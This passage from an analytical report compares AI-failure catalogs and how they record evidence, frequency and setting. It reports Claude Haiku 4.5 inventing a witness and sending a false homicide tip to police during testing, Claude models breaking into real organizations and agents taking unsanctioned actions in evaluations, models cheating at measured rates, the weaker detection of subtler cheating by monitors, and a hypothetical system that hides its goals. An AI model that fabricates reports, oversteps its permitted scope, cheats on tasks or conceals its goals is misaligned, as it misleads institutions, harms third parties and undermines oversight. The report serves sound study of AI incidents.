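| Cheating rates | Single cases, but not the rates (judgment) | Not enough information (judgment) | Issue (rule) | Probably not (judgment) | No (rule) |

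Each claim except the cheating rates fits in only one catalog. ATLAS is the only catalog with a grade of evidence on every entry, but none of the five claims fits there because none involves someone attacking an AI system or using one as a weapon.

### The Roomba, CoinRun and A2

The Roomba wouldn't qualify for the AI Incident Database because a robot that backs into chair legs hasn't harmed anyone. The weak source wouldn't rule it out, since Atherton and McGregor sometimes accept a single first-hand post as evidence. If the robot had backed into a toddler, the same post might have been enough for an incident number. Readers of the specification gaming list can see that the source is a tweet, but they have to decide for themselves how far to trust it.

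CoinRun belongs with the goal misgeneralization examples, and its source there provides a method, code and results. The incident database's editors could file the paper as an issue, since it demonstrates a weakness. They would more likely leave it out, because an agent that misses a coin in a video game poses little hazard. The MIT repository's rules exclude the paper because it covers a single kind of failure. If a broader document mentioned the experiment under a heading such as "goal misgeneralization", the repository would have an entry for that heading. The entry would include the experiment only if the person extracting the risk quoted that passage.

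A2 could also enter the MIT repository indirectly, through a general classification that covers AI systems that conceal their goals. Coders would probably record the cause as AI and the intent as intentional. The entry would have no field to show that nobody has built such a system.

When a source describes no qualifying event, Atherton and McGregor let editors of the incident database either file it as an issue or leave it out. Editors should leave A2 out, because the definition of an issue refers to harm by an AI system, and the system in A2 doesn't exist. The definition does cover harm that has yet to occur "or be detected", so it could fit A2 if the system existed and hid its goal well enough that nobody detected the harm.

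### A witness who did not exist

Anthropic was having Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police, which Claude filled in at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch.

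Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, a Greek news report, adds that Claude left the fields for a name and contact details blank, so it may have been following the ban on entering personal data while it invented a witness.

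Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and stopped the automated testing. It told the police on October 7. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip but found it in the website's records, marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the tip never reached the unit that vets tips and that the police saw no sign of unauthorized access to their systems. The police did not explain why the tip went to spam.

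The evidence that this happened is very good. Anthropic admitted something embarrassing, and the police, who were angry about the delay, found the submission in their own records. The two sides disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, but warned that the same behavior could do much more harm as models become more capable.

### Incident or issue?

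Four of the five questions in the incident database's guide are easy to answer for the false tip. There was a specific event, the AI system is known, the tip would not have existed without it, and the evidence is more than adequate. The hard question is whether there was harm or a credible near harm.

One reason to call the tip an issue is that nobody relied on it. Atherton and McGregor say that a chatbot's wrong answer is usually an issue or a product error if no one relies on it. A near harm has to involve a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and this tip was unlikely to start one. It named no suspect, gave no way to reach the witness and added almost nothing to what was already on the page, so a detective could have done little with it. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to treat every blocked probe as a near harm, and anyone who runs a public web form has to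 deal with junk submissions.

The argument for calling it an incident is that the error left the test. The guide presumes against counting model errors that "remain inside testing or private drafting". The closest comparison is an invented legal citation, which becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court. Claude likewise submitted its invention to an institution that acts on what people tell it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a murder case or drawn attention to an innocent person who matched the description.

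The tip caused some work even though it went to spam, because the police had to search their records and respond publicly. There is some precedent for counting this kind of work. The AI Incident Database's roundup of records added from May to July 2026 has a group that includes synthetic content that "imposed verification or correction costs". Its group for AI agents includes "evaluation contexts", so an event that begins in a test can still be an incident.

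The two sides also disagree about the spam marking, because an event is a near harm only if something outside the AI system stopped it. If a spam filter caught the tip, that safeguard belonged to the police website, not to Claude's testing setup, so it is more like the bank employee who stops a transfer to a scammer than the robot that detects its own fault.

On balance, "incident" is the better classification because there was near harm. The best argument against this is that the tip was vague, but nothing in the published instructions would have stopped Claude from adding a made-up description of a car, which would have given detectives something to look for.

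The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for events that result in actual harm, so the tip would instead be a hazard unless the extra police work counts as harm.

### What Incident 1751 shows

In late November 2026, the *Claude* page of the AI Incident Database listed the tip as Incident 1751, "Anthropic AI Agent Reportedly Submitted a Fabricated Homicide Tip to Police in Philadelphia", with five reports.

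The page lists the Philadelphia Police Department, police departments and law enforcement under "Harmed By". Atherton and McGregor define that field as covering parties who were harmed or nearly harmed, but the public heading leaves out "nearly harmed". A reader would therefore conclude that the police were harmed, when the stronger argument is that they were nearly harmed.

The word "reportedly" in the title of Incident 1751 is too weak for an event that both Anthropic and the police have confirmed. The title about Claude Opus 4.7's break-in at a real company has the same problem, but editors wrote that one before the October 2026 guide came out. They must have written the title of Incident 1751 at least six days after the guide's release, because the police learned of the tip only on October 7.

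The guide may partly explain this. Under the guide, editors should state an admitted event directly, but its title template for technical failures includes the word "Reportedly". An editor who copies the template will use the word however strong the evidence is. The AI Incident Database page for Incident 1499 also has "Alleged" before the line naming the developer, the deployer and the harmed parties. If such words appear by default, they can't help readers distinguish a confirmed event from a rumor.

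The title of Incident 1751 also doesn't mention the test, although the titles of four other incidents that began in Anthropic's tests (1627, 1628, 1629 and 1685) include the word "Evaluation". Someone scanning the list could reasonably assume that Incident 1751 happened in ordinary use, perhaps because a customer had asked Claude to contact the police.

In the total for the AI Incident Database, this unread message counts as much as Incident 1479, the Florida woman's false police reports.

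The false tip is harder to place on the two research lists. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviors in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That doesn't fit the tip well, because there was no restriction on forms to work around. The tip isn't a "clear hack" either, since there is no sign that the false message raised a score. It looks more like a gap in the instructions. It could be goal misgeneralization, but establishing that would require knowing what Claude's training had rewarded.

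### Cheating rates and their denominators

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) answers a question that the other four claims mostly leave open, which is how often a failure happens. Its results for five models were:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
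| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is a share of the runs in which the model could have cheated. At these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated in 8 of 1,000 such runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 628, a difference of nearly 80 times. A collection of single cases might include one example from each model, and readers would learn only that both sometimes cheat.

An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how much the cheating varied between them. If every scenario had the same number of runs, Gemini 4 Neon's 8% could mean that it cheated in 8% of the runs of each scenario, or that it cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would have far more reason to worry than the average suggests.

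The rates also depend on what counts as cheating and on how well the testers detect it. In its tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It did not specifically prompt any model to cheat. An automated monitor reviews each model's reasoning and actions, and because the monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check each successful cheat it reported, but says its figures cover only what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

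Missed cases can distort comparisons between models. If there are no false alarms,

measured rate = true rate × share of cheating that the monitor detects.

Suppose two models both cheat in 10% of runs, but a monitor catches 80% of the first model's cheating and only 20% of the second's, because the second is subtler. Their measured rates would be 8% and 2%, so the second model would seem to cheat a quarter as often. Differences in detection can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 0.8% and 62.8%, but they could explain part of the gap between 4.1% and 8.0%.

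### Where could a rate go?

The incident database's guide has rules for aggregate studies and for failures that stay inside testing. Under those rules, the cheating rates Gray Swan found would fairly clearly be an "issue" at most, the same category as a general worry about propaganda.

However, the AI Incident Database has treated a rate as an incident before. Its *Anthropic* page includes Incident 734, a June 2024 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard tried 570 prompts on 10 chatbots and found that they repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of their responses. The entry's title includes the 33% figure. The database still listed the audit as an incident on December 2, 2026, two months after the new guide.

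Under the current guide, NewsGuard's audit looks more like an issue, because the responses it counted went to NewsGuard's own auditors and the record's summary identifies no member of the public whom a chatbot misled. One could still defend the record because the false stories came from a real network of fake news sites. The record also shows that a title and description can include a rate even though the database has no field for one.

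More often, catalogs omit the denominator. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found the three break-ins behind Incidents 1627, 1628 and 1629 by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The summaries of the three incidents leave this number out. Three in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, but Incident 1627 alone involved four runs, so at least six runs went wrong, or about 1 in 23,500.

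Neither figure is a rate for Anthropic's customers. Anthropic said the models in these evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models. If some of the 141,000 runs gave the model no way to reach the internet, the rate among the remaining runs would be higher.

Incident 1633 concerns similar tests by the UK institute. According to the Colorado news outlet KRDO, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 runs across 122 cybersecurity challenges. That is about 8% of runs if the institute ran each challenge once, and less if it ran them several times. The editors recorded these 10 runs as one incident, but recorded at least six runs at Anthropic as three incidents. Readers therefore can't infer how many runs went wrong from the number of incidents, even among failures in tests.

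Other catalogs would record even less of Gray Swan's results. Krakovna could add a case of cheating to the specification gaming list, but the list has no column for how often agents cheated. She would also have to decide whether breaking an explicit rule counts as specification gaming. The boat in CoastRunners broke no rule. An agent that cheats, however, may earn a high score by doing something its instructions prohibit. The case fits if the "stated objective" is the score, but less well if the objective includes the instructions.

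The tracker would qualify for the MIT repository only if it also offered a general classification of AI risks. The repository would then list the names of the risks without the percentages. A high rate of cheating is not enough to count as goal misgeneralization, because it doesn't show whether training rewarded the cheating.

### What a reader learns from each catalog

The table compares the catalogs on the five questions about evidence and shows the usual case for each. "Field" means the entry has a place for the answer. "Rule" means the answer follows from what the catalog accepts. "Wording" means the answer depends on how the editors phrase the title. "Source link only" means a reader must look in the source for the answer. "Absent" means the answer is missing from the entry and rarely in the source.

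| Catalog | Did it happen? | In what setting? | Who says so? | Can anyone repeat it? | How often does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming list | source link only | source link only | field | source link only | absent |
| Goal misgeneralization examples | rule | rule | source link only | source link only | source link only |
| AI Incident Database | rule | wording | field | absent | absent |
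| MIT AI Risk Repository | source link only | source link only | field | absent | absent |
| MITRE ATLAS | field | field | source link only | source link only | absent |

Some of these cells are judgment calls. The row for the goal misgeneralization examples draws on the published cases and the call for submissions, which asks for failures that people have come across in AI research. For the AI Incident Database, "rule" means only that somebody alleges the event, and some records also have CSET's fields about testing. ATLAS gets "source link only" for who says so, although most of its Realized entries list no references.

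No catalog has a field for more than two of the five answers, and none has a field for frequency. ATLAS is strongest on whether something happened and in what setting, but readers often have to search its case studies to find the source. The specification gaming list and the MIT repository name their sources but leave readers to find the other answers themselves.

### How purpose explains the gaps

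None of the five collections has separate labels for anecdotes, experiments and speculation. Each makes the distinctions its users need most, and these differ largely because the compilers had different aims.

Krakovna wanted to show that specification gaming takes many forms. A skeptic could dismiss speculation, so the list contains only cases that somebody says happened. An anecdote is nearly as useful as an experiment for showing variety, and the list includes both.

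The goal misgeneralization examples are meant to show that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its rewards are right. Showing this requires knowing what the training rewarded, which usually only the researchers know. The examples are therefore mostly experiments, and an anecdote would rarely contain enough information to qualify. The invitation's wording excludes speculation, although A2 appears in the same paper as the experiments.

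The incident database's editors want people to learn from accidents, as the aviation industry does. They separate events with consequences from everything else, and they accept anecdotes because many harms would go unrecorded if they required proof. Experiments and speculation can be classified as issues, since neither has harmed anyone.

ATLAS is for people who defend AI systems and have to decide which attacks to prepare for first. They need to know whether attackers already use a technique, so ATLAS separates research results from real attacks. It doesn't separate well-documented attacks from poorly documented ones, though defenders would benefit from knowing the difference.

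The MIT repository draws none of these distinctions because it is a guide to what people have written. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since built a prototype called the AI Risk Navigator, which connects the repository's risks to incidents, laws and countermeasures through shared categories. A reader who finds a forecast could use it to look for related events. But a shared category doesn't show that a particular incident is an example of a particular risk.

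The catalogs' purposes don't justify every gap. The specification gaming list could add a column for the type of source and stay just as varied, and the incident database's editors could apply their existing rule for confirmed events to Incident 1751. The lack of cheating rates is easier to defend. People can still learn from a 1998 case of specification gaming, but a cheating rate describes one version of one model in one set of tests, and it may be of little use for judging the version that replaces it a few months later.
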